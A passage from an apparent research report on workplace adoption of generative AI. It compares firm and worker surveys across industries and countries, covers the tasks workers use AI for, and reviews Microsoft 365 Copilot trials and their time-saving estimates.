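Some of the discrepancy may arise because the Census survey covers only businesses with employees, while surveys of workers can include people who work for the government or for themselves. Workers may also exaggerate their use. The most likely explanation, though, is that the person answering for a company with hundreds of employees doesn't know about everyone there who uses generative AI.

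The two kinds of survey agree much more closely on which industries use AI most. The table below combines Allen's late-2025 figures from the Census survey of firms and the Real-Time Population Survey of workers.

| Industry | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
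| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Industries rank in almost the same order in both columns, with only professional services and finance swapping places, by one point. But in information, the share of workers using AI is about twice the share of firms, and in wholesale trade it is nearly four times as high. Firm surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many people in a given industry use AI, even though they show fairly well where it is common.

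### Are European firms ahead of American ones?

Surveys of workers show that Americans are more likely than Europeans to use AI on the job, but surveys of firms used to suggest the opposite. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI according to the Census Bureau, compared with around 20% of European firms in the survey that Eurostat coordinates.

The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this contradiction to differences in the survey questions. The European survey lists eight technologies, including speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. It also asks what firms use AI for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and 21% in production. At the time, the Census Bureau asked only about production. About 4% of all EU firms use AI in production,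 so the United States was ahead on the closest available comparison. Among European countries, only Austria and Sweden had a higher rate.

The St. Louis Fed then estimated how many US firms would say yes to the broader European question. Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average about five times the share that use it in production. The Fed applied this relationship to the US production figure of 7% and estimated 34% for the United States, roughly level with the Netherlands. But when the Census Bureau broadened its own question a few months later, only 17% of firms said yes. By then the production figure had reached 10%, so the same relationship would have predicted 45%.

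The St. Louis Fed thinks the gap may remain because the Census Bureau still asks a single general question with only a few examples. Leaving out the smallest firms, as the European survey does, barely changes the US rate.

US firms may also have read the old question less literally than the estimate assumes. European firms see marketing and accounting listed as separate purposes when they report how they use AI, so they have a clear reason not to count them as production. US firms saw only the phrase "goods or services", and an advertising agency might well have included nearly everything it did. That would explain why broadening the question less than doubled the US rate when the European pattern implied a fivefold increase. It would also mean that the true US figure is lower than 34%.

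Yotzov and colleagues ran a better test by asking firms in different countries the same thing. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the list of seven technologies to nearly 6,000 senior executives through four existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks. In the United States, 78% of firms used AI, compared with 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The Australian figure is not employment-weighted, so it is not quite comparable with the others. The results cover only two European countries, but like the surveys of workers, they show higher use in the United States than in Europe. Why American workers use AI more is a separate question, which involves the make-up of the workforce and how firms are managed.

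### What executives report about their own use and spending

Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI. This average weights countries by number of responses, so Britain and Germany count for more. The most common type was text generation with large language models, used by 41% of firms, followed by visual content creation and machine learning for data processing, at around 30% each. Only 9% used robotics.

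Yotzov and colleagues recruited the executives in the US and UK panels by telephone, checked their positions and did not pay them, because online surveys that pay specialised groups to respond can attract many impostors. They also found that executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment were closely related to the actual results a year later. This is good evidence that the respondents are genuine and know their businesses, but it does not show that they know which software their staff use.

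The executives answered a simpler question about how much they personally use AI in a typical working week. Of these executives, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. Yotzov and colleagues gave each band a typical value, such as half an hour for "up to 1 hour", and calculated an average of 1.5 hours a week overall and 1.7 hours among US executives.

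They also asked about 3,000 US workers how much they used generative AI at work. The average was 1.8 hours a week, counting non-users as zero. That is 4.5% of a 40-hour week, close to the 5.2% of working time that the Real-Time Population Survey found in early 2026. Estimates of the hours people spend on AI agree far better than estimates of how many firms have adopted it, perhaps because people are describing their own week and don't have to decide what counts as adoption by a business.

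Executives and workers do disagree about AI's future effects. US executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years, while US employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives also expect a larger productivity gain, of 2.3% compared with 0.9%. Allen links this optimism to social desirability bias, because leaders who expect AI to benefit their firms may be keen to say they have adopted it. But about nine in ten executives in the four countries said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. If they had been trying hard to impress, they would probably have claimed larger effects.

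Spending data also suggest that much adoption is light. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had spent or invested money on AI in the previous 12 months, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow at most firms".

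Firms with fewer than 500 workers planned to spend a median of $12,500 on AI in 2026. The median among larger firms was $300,000, and about 30% of them planned to spend more than $1 million. Per employee, however, the smaller firms planned to spend more, with a median of $357 for the year (about $30 a month) compared with $258 (about $22 a month) at larger firms. Most of the planned spending was for subscriptions, services and training, with less for hardware or for software that firms develop themselves.

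Defining adoption by spending lets a finance chief look up the answer. Ramp's index of paid AI subscriptions uses payment records, so it does not rely on anyone's memory or interpretation of a question. The jump in November 2025 also confirmed Ramp's claim that the old Census question missed firms that used AI for back-office work.

But payment data leave out a good deal of AI use. They exclude free chatbots and subscriptions that employees buy with their own money. They can also miss an AI assistant that comes with office software a firm already pays for, because the invoice may not change. Payments also include subscriptions that nobody uses, and Ramp's data cover only its own clients, which may be more comfortable with new software than most businesses. An index based on payments can even move in the wrong direction. If a software company stopped charging separately for its AI assistant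 and gave it to every customer, the number of firms paying for AI could fall while more of their workers began to use it.

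## Which tasks do workers outside technology use AI for?

People who use AI at work mostly use it to write, look things up and get general help with problems. Surveys of both workers and firms show this, although their estimates of the number of users differ. Specialised uses are much rarer, and fewer than a tenth of US employees make slides or write code with AI.

*Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes several workers who use AI for ordinary tasks. Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, writes rough notes to parents and has a chatbot tidy them up in the tone she wants. Gene Walinski works in the electrical department of a hardware store in Florida. About once an hour, he uses an AI assistant on his own phone to answer customers' questions about products he doesn't know well. Using AI that often is unusual in retail.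 Andrea Tanzi, an investment banker in New York, uses AI every day to condense documents and data sets that would otherwise take him several hours to review.

### Writing and search come first

In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup asked employees who use AI what they use it for. Kemp reports the answers as shares of AI users, who were 52% of all employees. Multiplying by 0.52 converts these to shares of all employees, so the 17% of users who make slides with AI are about 9% of employees. The last column of the table shows, for each use, the share of those users who say AI has had a positive effect on their productivity.

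| Use | Share of AI users | Share of all employees | Say AI helps their productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 27% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 25% | 65% |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | 20% | – |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 9% | 75% |
| Presentations or slides | 17% | 9% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 8% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 8% | 77% |

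These figures cover every industry, including technology. Technology workers probably account for much of the coding, but they are too small a part of the workforce to explain why a quarter of all employees write or search with AI.

Routine users were more likely than occasional users to report every use that Gallup measured. The relative gap was especially large for specialised uses. For example, 22% of routine users and 8% of occasional users said they used AI for coding, and the shares for automation were almost the same as those for coding. About four in five people who code with AI are therefore routine users. People who use AI a few times a year are more likely to use it to draft text or look something up than for these specialised tasks.

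The share of workers who use AI for email is less certain. Kemp lists "email or communication management" among the uses for which routine users are furthest ahead of occasional ones. It was not among the three most common uses, so its share must be below 39% of AI users, or 20% of all employees. An earlier Gallup survey from spring 2025, summarised by the chart website Voronoi, put email or communication tools at 9% of AI users. At that time 40% of employees used AI, so that is about 4% of all employees.

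The true share was almost certainly higher. In 2025 Gallup asked which types of AI tool people used, and 61% of users chose chatbots or virtual assistants. Someone who drafted emails in ChatGPT could have ticked only that box. Search seems to have been undercounted in the same way. Only 10% of users said in 2025 that they used AI-powered search tools, but a year later 49% reported using AI for search or research. A real change of that size seems unlikely, since Kemp found that what people used AI for had hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The most common purposes in both years were consolidating information and generating ideas, each reported by around four in ten users.

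Even the 2026 wording may miss some use of AI for email. Workers could take "email or communication management" to mean software that sorts an inbox, so Hatzidakis might well count her notes to parents as writing and editing.

### What the productivity ratings measure

The less common uses have the highest productivity ratings. Respondents rated AI's effect on their overall productivity, not the effect of each use, so the ratings don't show that AI is better at making slides than at searching. For example, someone who writes with AI every day and makes slides with it once a quarter gives one rating, which counts equally towards both rows of the table.

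People with specialised uses probably also use AI for more purposes overall, and employees who use it for more purposes are more likely to say it helps their productivity. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 45% of employees who use AI for one or two purposes say this, compared with 66% for three or four, 78% for five or six, and 90% for seven or more. Among those who make slides with AI, the share is 76%. If half of them used AI for three or four purposes and the other half for seven or more, the share would be 78% even if AI didn't help with slides at all.

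Kemp warns that the link between using AI in more ways and being more productive does not prove that adding uses raises productivity. Employees who get more value from AI may look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities to do so. The ratings also differ by seniority, with 21% of leaders calling the effect "extremely positive" compared with 13% of employees who manage nobody.

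Asking about each task separately is a better approach, and the research group Epoch AI did this in July 2026. Its *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults from a probability-based panel about ten common office and professional tasks. Workers said a task now took less time in 37% of cases where AI helped with part of it, and in 53% of cases where AI did most or all of it. They said about one in six tasks took longer than before, however much of the task AI did.

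These answers show that AI usually does only part of a task. The share of workers who have AI do all or nearly all of a task was highest for designing computer systems or software, at 10%, and below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Workers used two thirds of what AI produced unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. These answers don't establish cause either, because people may hand over more of a task when they are in a hurry or when AI does it well.

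### The Census Bureau's two lists

The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 37% of all workers in its March 2026 household survey had used AI to search for information or technical help. The shares were 32% for writing communications, documentation or instructions, 32% for generating ideas, 31% for interpreting, translating or summarising information, and 27% for administrative tasks. CBS News also reports less common uses, including data analysis or visualisation (21%), tutoring or training (16%) and customer support (12%).

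Most comparable shares are higher in the Census survey than in Gallup's, although the two surveys find about the same number of users. In the Census survey, 37% of workers use AI for search and 21% for data analysis, compared with 25% and 9% of employees in Gallup's. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup's "data science or analytics" sounds like a specialist's job, while someone who asks a chatbot for help with a chart could reasonably choose the Census survey's "data analysis or visualization". The eight Census shares add up to 208%, and 55% of workers use AI, so the average user has tried it for nearly four of the 11 tasks.

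At most about 32% draft emails with AI. That is the share who use it to write communications, documentation or instructions, which includes nearly everyone who drafts emails with AI, as well as people who use it only for manuals or reports.

Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, 46% had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 25% of those with some college education and 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. This is unsurprising, since graduates are more likely to have jobs that involve long documents. Men were more likely than women to search with AI (42% compared with 31%), but the survey found no significant difference between younger and older workers.

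The same kinds of task are most common in the Bureau's survey of firms, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report that workers use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. At 65% of firms, workers use it for three tasks or fewer.

Writing has a much larger lead here than in the surveys of workers, perhaps because the person filling in the form has seen drafts that colleagues produced with AI but doesn't know what they use it to look up. If so, the 65% is too high, because respondents can count only the tasks they know about. The lead may also be partly due to counting a firm if even one person writes with AI, since nearly every office has someone who writes letters. This explanation is less likely, because counting firms this way should raise the figure for search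 as well.

### How to measure use task by task

A list of activities such as writing and searching doesn't show what they are for. The O*NET questions in the Real-Time Population Survey collect this information by starting from each person's occupation. Respondents type in their job title, and the software suggests matches from more than 40,000 occupation names. About 40% accept a suggestion. The others see the five occupations that an algorithm ranks as most likely, given their job title and industry. Bick and colleagues drop the roughly 4% of workers who say that none of the five fits.

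Bick and colleagues choose the ten tasks that each respondent sees using O*NET ratings, in which workers in the respondent's occupation score the importance of their tasks from 1 to 5. O*NET's own task statements can be long and technical, so Bick and colleagues use the about 2,000 simpler descriptions that O*NET links to them, such as "Prepare research reports".

On average, respondents say they do 4.7 of their ten tasks, and a task's adoption rate counts only the people who do it.

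The results combine answers from nearly 14,000 workers in four quarterly surveys, from August 2025 to May 2026. Use was growing over that period, so current rates are probably a little higher than these averages. Tasks with high adoption in one quarter mostly had high adoption in the others, which suggests that people were not answering at random.

| | Highest adoption rates | Lowest adoption rates |
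|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Computer and information research scientists (87%), information security analysts (85%), network and computer systems administrators (82%) | Animal caretakers (5%), receptionists and information clerks (8%), practical and vocational nurses (10%) |
| Tasks | Reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%), designing integrated computer systems (60%) | Driving trucks, presenting menus to customers, preparing patient treatment areas (all 0%) |

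Six of the ten occupations with the highest rates of AI use are in computing. The other four are public relations specialists, personal financial advisers, chief executives, and market research analysts and marketing specialists, all at about 80%. People in these four occupations do little or no programming but produce a lot of text and analysis.

Some of the 0% rates may be due to small samples, because Bick and colleagues include tasks that as few as 20 respondents do. If one in ten people who do a task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would still contain no users about one time in eight. The 0% rate for driving trucks is easy to believe, but the 0% rate for "Record service or repair activities" is less convincing because that task is paperwork.

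Epoch AI's survey provides a partial check, since it also calculates rates among people who do each task. Among workers who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for it, close to the 60% for the similar task in the Real-Time Population Survey. The share was 46% for analysing data and 25% for maintaining records. But only 39% of people who read work documents use AI for that, far below the Real-Time Population Survey's 61% for reading documents to gather technical information. The difference makes sense because Epoch AI's category includes anyone who reads documents for work, while Bick and colleagues show their version only to people in occupations for which reading technical material is one of the ten most important tasks.

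### Many occupations, but few tasks

Bick and colleagues describe the use of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". It is widespread because more than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, as do more than 40% of tasks. It is shallow because only 40% of occupations have rates above 50%, and only 16% exceed 70%. Among tasks, fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. (In these percentages, occupations with more people and tasks with more respondents count for more.)

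The share of financial advisers who use generative AI can reach 80% even though no single task's adoption rate reaches 70%, because different advisers use it for different tasks. In a hypothetical firm, ten advisers each do the same five tasks, and eight of them use generative AI for two tasks each. That makes 16 uses out of a possible 50, so the average adoption rate for a task is 32%, while 80% of the advisers use generative AI.

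This also means a high rate for an occupation is weak evidence of how much of its work involves AI, and people doing the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it.

### Why clerical workers use AI less than predicted

Before researchers had data on how workers used generative AI, they tried to predict which tasks or occupations it could help with. These predictions are called exposure scores. In one widely used set, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in it. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed.

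Bick and colleagues compared the scores from Eloundou and colleagues with actual adoption rates and calculated the typical rate for each score. In the table below, "predicted" means this typical rate. For example, 54% of receptionists would use generative AI if they followed the general pattern across occupations.

| Occupation | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
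| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 34% | 61% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |

The scores predict adoption fairly well, accounting for about half of its variation across occupations. The clearest exception is clerical workers, who use generative AI far less than their scores imply. This is surprising because much of their work is handling text and records, which seems well suited to a language model.

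Privacy and the harm mistakes could cause are likely reasons why medical secretaries, who handle patients' records, make little use of generative AI. Bick and colleagues also find low adoption in similar work. Only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use generative AI to do so, compared with a predicted 28%. Among people who prepare health or medical documents, 15% use it for that task, against the same prediction of 28%.

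Privacy seems less likely to explain why so few receptionists use generative AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may also have fewer of the necessary technical skills, less to gain from working faster, and standard procedures that leave little room for experiment. Chief executives and special education teachers have more freedom to decide how they work. This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure this freedom, so it can't test it.

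Some of the gap may also come from what the survey counts. If a company's chatbot answers customers' simple questions, AI is doing part of the customer service work, but the representative who takes the remaining calls could truthfully say they don't use it.

Low use among clerical workers is compatible with the Census Bureau's finding that 27% of all workers use AI for administrative tasks, because people in other jobs also do a lot of administrative work. Tanzi, the investment banker, uses his bank's internal chatbot for administrative tasks.

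Some of the higher-than-predicted adoption rates may be due to chance. The rate is 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, against a predicted 21%, and 61% among construction equipment operators, against a predicted 20%. Bick and colleagues point out that such jobs also involve planning and finding information. But their data include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and with a sample that small, a rate of 49% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The occupations with the largest gaps also tend to be those with the largest errors. The result for clerical work is more believable because it appears in several related occupations.

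### Where email and slides go in a list of duties

Surveys that use O*NET tasks are a poor source of information about email and slides because O*NET mostly describes work by its purpose. According to Bick and colleagues, only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing written materials as a task. Far more people edit text at work, but for most of them O*NET includes editing in a broader task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

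The opposite is true of directing an organisation's operations, activities or procedures, a task in occupations that employ 43% of workers. About a third of the people who do this task use generative AI for it, and it accounts for the largest share of reported AI use in the survey of any task at that level of detail. A restaurant manager might use a chatbot to write an email about new shift patterns and then to make slides for a staff meeting. Both uses would probably fall under this one task, and the survey would not show that one produced an email and the other slides.

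The survey also misses some of this work because it covers only the ten most important tasks for each occupation. An electrician may write to customers every day, but if correspondence is not among those ten tasks, the survey cannot record that AI helps with it.

The same use can therefore appear under different names. Hatzidakis's use of AI falls under writing and editing in Gallup's list, but under keeping parents informed in a list of a teacher's duties. Walinski's falls under searching for information in the first kind of list and answering customers' questions in the second. Lists of activities better show how many people write with AI, while lists of duties better show which parts of their jobs it helps with. Earlier rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey asked about basic activities instead of O*NET tasks, and writing was the most common use there too.

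## What happens when offices are given an AI assistant?

Unlike surveys of existing users, trials can show whether people's working weeks change once they have an AI assistant. In a trial, an employer gives licences to some of its staff, then counts how often they use the assistant or measures what happens to their work. The trials below all tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid assistant inside Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings and chat), Word, PowerPoint and Excel.

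The studies ran between September 2023 and March 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The results are therefore a better guide to which office tasks an assistant helps with, and to how much the findings depend on how they were measured, than to how much time AI saves today.

### Six months with Copilot at 66 firms

The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 7,137 office workers, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, although Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results.

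Microsoft let each firm buy only 300 Copilot licences at the time, a small fraction of what it needed to cover all its office staff. Firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random, and to recruit at least two workers for every licence assigned this way. The recruits who didn't get a licence went without Copilot for six months as a comparison group. Those who did could use it as much or as little as they liked. Microsoft's usage logs recorded actions such as opening an email or joining a meeting, but the researchers never saw what anyone wrote.

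More than 90% of the workers who received Copilot tried it, but only 1.6% used it every week. The average worker used it at least once in 41% of the weeks. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when licences arrived, then settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Use also varied widely between firms. Workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's employer predicted their use far better than their industry or the time they had previously spent on email and meetings did.

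### Less time on email, but not in meetings

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving a Copilot licence reduced this by 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes per working day. The estimate compares everyone who received a licence with everyone who did not, so it includes licence holders who never opened Copilot.

For regular users, meaning those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%. They used the random assignment of licences to estimate this, rather than comparing regular users with everyone else, because people who adopt a new tool readily may differ in other ways. Their two estimates imply that receiving a licence turned about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users. The 3.6 hours assumes that these 36 workers account for the entire average saving of 1.3 hours. If occasional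 users also saved time, the 3.6 hours is too high, but the 1.3 hours is unaffected.

Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, and about as quickly, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. But some of the reduction may come from how the logs measure time. Emails opened less than 15 minutes apart count as one session, which can include a few minutes of other work, so someone who reads the same emails in fewer, denser batches will appear to spend less time on email. Workers with Copilot did batch their email like this, and gained 1.4 hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. Dillon and colleagues call this concentration time, though a long meeting could count too.

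By contrast, time in meetings did not change significantly from the original average of 5.2 hours a week. This was despite people using Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, mostly because it can transcribe and summarise meetings. The summaries could still have saved time afterwards for people who no longer had to type up notes, but meeting length doesn't include that time.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. Workers can decide how to handle their own email, but they need colleagues to agree to shorten a weekly meeting. Those with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which is an individual choice. However, having more colleagues with Copilot made no significant difference to the results, though one might expect it to if coordination were the obstacle. This was a weak test, because even in the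 half of the sample whose colleagues had more access, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average.

There is less evidence on documents because fewer than half of the workers used Word regularly. Among those who did, regular Copilot users finished documents that had several contributors about three days sooner, 25% less than the average of 12 days. Documents that they wrote alone took as long as before. These figures measure the time from creating a document to finishing it, not the hours spent writing, so they can miss time savings. For example, a manager who saves two hours on a report by using Copilot may still send it on the day it is due.

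*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that people with access created "modestly more" Word documents. In the later analysis, the increase in completed documents was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The comparison group could use ChatGPT and other assistants throughout the experiment, and some of its members also got Copilot licences. The experiment therefore measures what people gained from being offered Copilot in addition to any AI they already used. The effect of having an assistant instead of none could be larger.

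### Twenty-six minutes a day in the British civil service

The UK government ran a much larger trial in the last three months of 2024, with 20,000 licences across 12 organisations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

This figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. The 7,115 respondents chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, except for the top band, which it counted as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured the time directly.

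The respondents also seem to have been keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while the logs showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the inactive licence holders saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the active respondents, the average saving across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. It would be lower still if respondents used Copilot more than other active users did.

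The Department for Work and Pensions took part in the cross-government trial and continued its own until March 2025. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, covers 3,549 staff and, unlike the cross-government report, includes a survey of people without Copilot. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports an estimated saving of 19 minutes a day. Most participants were corporate staff in central offices.

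The comparison group is less useful here than in the Microsoft experiment. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department acknowledged that it did not allocate licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on what people reported. Without random allocation, staff who expected to benefit from Copilot may have been more likely to get it.

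### One department kept diaries and ran tests

The Department for Business and Trade also took part in the cross-government trial, but it examined the use of its 1,000 licences more closely. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), combined Microsoft's logs with a one-week diary and a small set of observed tests.

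In the diary, staff recorded each task for which they used Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. They also noted whether they used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. For example, half an hour spent on slides that were never used counted as minus half an hour.

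| Task | Times recorded | Average hours saved, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Making or editing slides | 81 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

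Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded that task gives a total saving of roughly 610 hours for the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed. That is about two hours per person for the week, or 25 minutes per working day, which is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey. It is also close to the average saving per user in the Real-Time Population Survey. Without the adjustments, the diaries imply a saving more than twice as large.

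The adjustment for extra tasks may be too severe, because it counts the time spent on them but not any benefit. A civil servant who asks Copilot to summarise a report she would otherwise not have read spends ten extra minutes, but she may learn something useful.

In the tests, three Copilot users and three colleagues without it made slides and analysed data. Another three users and two non-users wrote summaries and emails. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot then scored the work from 1 to 5.

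| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

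So few people took the tests that a single slow reader could account for much of the half-hour difference in summarising time, so the Department for Business and Trade treats the tests only as a supplement to the diaries. The tests are still useful for checking whether their results agree with the diaries.

Copilot improved the emails in the test but saved only 13 seconds, and the diaries also show a small time saving. It helped more with checking. People spent less time than usual checking 51% of the emails they recorded writing with Copilot.

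For slides, the tests showed a saving of nearly eight minutes, while the diaries showed none. These results fit together quite well, although the department sees them as conflicting. A tool can save time on a first draft without saving any on the finished presentation. Copilot made slides quickly in the tests, but they were poor. People also reported an initial saving of 0.8 hours in the diaries, but it disappeared once the analysts accounted for slides that nobody used and slides that nobody would otherwise have made.

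In its cross-government results, the Government Digital Service reported savings of 19 minutes on presentations, and suggested that training could add to the total because so few people used Copilot in PowerPoint. Results from the Department for Business and Trade cast doubt on the case for training. People there were satisfied with only 54% of slide-making tasks, compared with an average of 80% across all kinds of task. People may have rarely used Copilot for slides because it made them badly.

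The results for spreadsheets are harder to reconcile. Diary keepers thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, even after the adjustments, but Copilot users in the tests were slower and less accurate. The test users may have been unlucky or inexperienced. Some diary keepers may also have saved time but missed errors in their analyses.

### Could so few prompts save so much time?

According to the department's logs, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Users averaged 72 actions each over the whole pilot, or 1.14 per working day. That daily average isn't adjusted for holidays or part-time work, so the rate on days people actually worked was somewhat higher.

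If the average licence holder took 1.14 actions and saved 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a meeting or drafting a briefing might save that much, but writing an email would not. The 26-minute figure therefore probably doesn't apply to everyone with a licence, although it could be right for the heavier users who tend to answer surveys.

The diaries probably came from heavier users too. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary that the department could analyse, and volunteers wrote 82% of these. The diary keepers recorded an average of 4.7 tasks for the week, while the average user took an estimated 5.7 actions a week, based on the logs. Since a task often takes more than one prompt, the 4.7 tasks very likely involved more than 5.7 actions.

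But workers sometimes report smaller savings than the logs show. The diaries imply a saving of only about 13 minutes a week on writing emails and summarising messages, compared with the 77 minutes that Dillon and colleagues measured. The two groups worked in different organisations and at different times, but workers may also overlook some savings. Someone who reads a summary instead of the 20 messages in an email chain might write down a saving of a few minutes, while the logs would show the whole drop in email time.

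### Two verdicts from Australia

Australia tested Copilot earlier, in the first half of 2024, with more than 7,600 government staff at dozens of agencies, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. The official evaluation called their use "moderate". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that one in three used Copilot daily, mainly for summarising and rewriting, although 86% wanted to keep it. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that another 46% used it a few times a week and 21% a few times a month. The three usage shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out anyone who never used it.

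Information Age also reports savings of around an hour a day on some kinds of task. This is not the average daily saving across all staff, so it does not show that Australians saved twice as much time as British civil servants.

The Australian Treasury (2025) reported less favourable results from its own trial. It gave Copilot to 218 staff for 14 weeks from May 2024, and its Australian Centre for Evaluation surveyed them and their managers and held focus groups. By the end, only about a quarter said they used Copilot frequently, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*. Staff found it helpful for basic administrative tasks, but it did not meet their expectations for more complex work.

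### Having a licence and using it

| Trial | Staff with a licence | Weekly use | Daily use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 firms, 2023–24 | about 3,570 | 37% | – | Logs |
| UK Department for Business and Trade, 2024 | 1,000 | 64% | 30% | Logs |
| UK cross-government, 2024 | 20,000 | 82% | 39% | Survey |
| Australian government, 2024 | more than 7,600 | 79% | 33% | Survey |

The rates in the table measure slightly different things. The logs count one use in a week as weekly use, while the two surveys' weekly figures include only people who said they used Copilot at least a few times a week. The UK survey's 39% is for people who used it several times a day, while the Department for Business and Trade's 30% requires only one use. The surveys have higher rates than the logs, even though these definitions should make them lower.

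Respondents must have been unusually active, or have overstated their use, or both. Timing may also explain some of the gap with the 66 firms, since that experiment began when Copilot was new and continued after the initial interest had worn off. Timing cannot explain the gap between the two UK results, which cover the same three months.

The Government Digital Service also published an "adoption rate" of about 80%, but this is the share of licence holders who used the assistant at least once in the previous 30 days and does not measure how heavily they used it.

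Copilot use varied by program. Across government, the share of people using it during a 30-day period reached 71% in Teams but never exceeded 24% in PowerPoint or 23% in Excel. At the Department for Business and Trade, between 10% and 15% of licence holders used it on any single day in each of Word, Teams and Outlook, and at most 7% in PowerPoint or Excel. Gallup's 2026 figures also show slides and data analysis far behind writing, so the pattern has continued beyond the early versions of Copilot.

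These rates also apply only to people with licences. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees bought the maximum of 300 licences in early 2024, and 37% of the holders used Copilot in a typical week. That would be 111 people, or about 1% of the workforce. The firm could still truthfully report that most licence holders had tried the tool.

### Why saved time may not become extra output

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot led to higher productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. But the department could easily have missed a moderate improvement, because it heard from only six people without Copilot and collected little data on productivity, which was not a main aim of the evaluation.

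Dillon and colleagues had far more data but no direct measure of productivity. They counted documents and email replies, and neither rose significantly. This is weak evidence about output, because an analyst who spends the extra hour improving a forecast does better work without producing another document.

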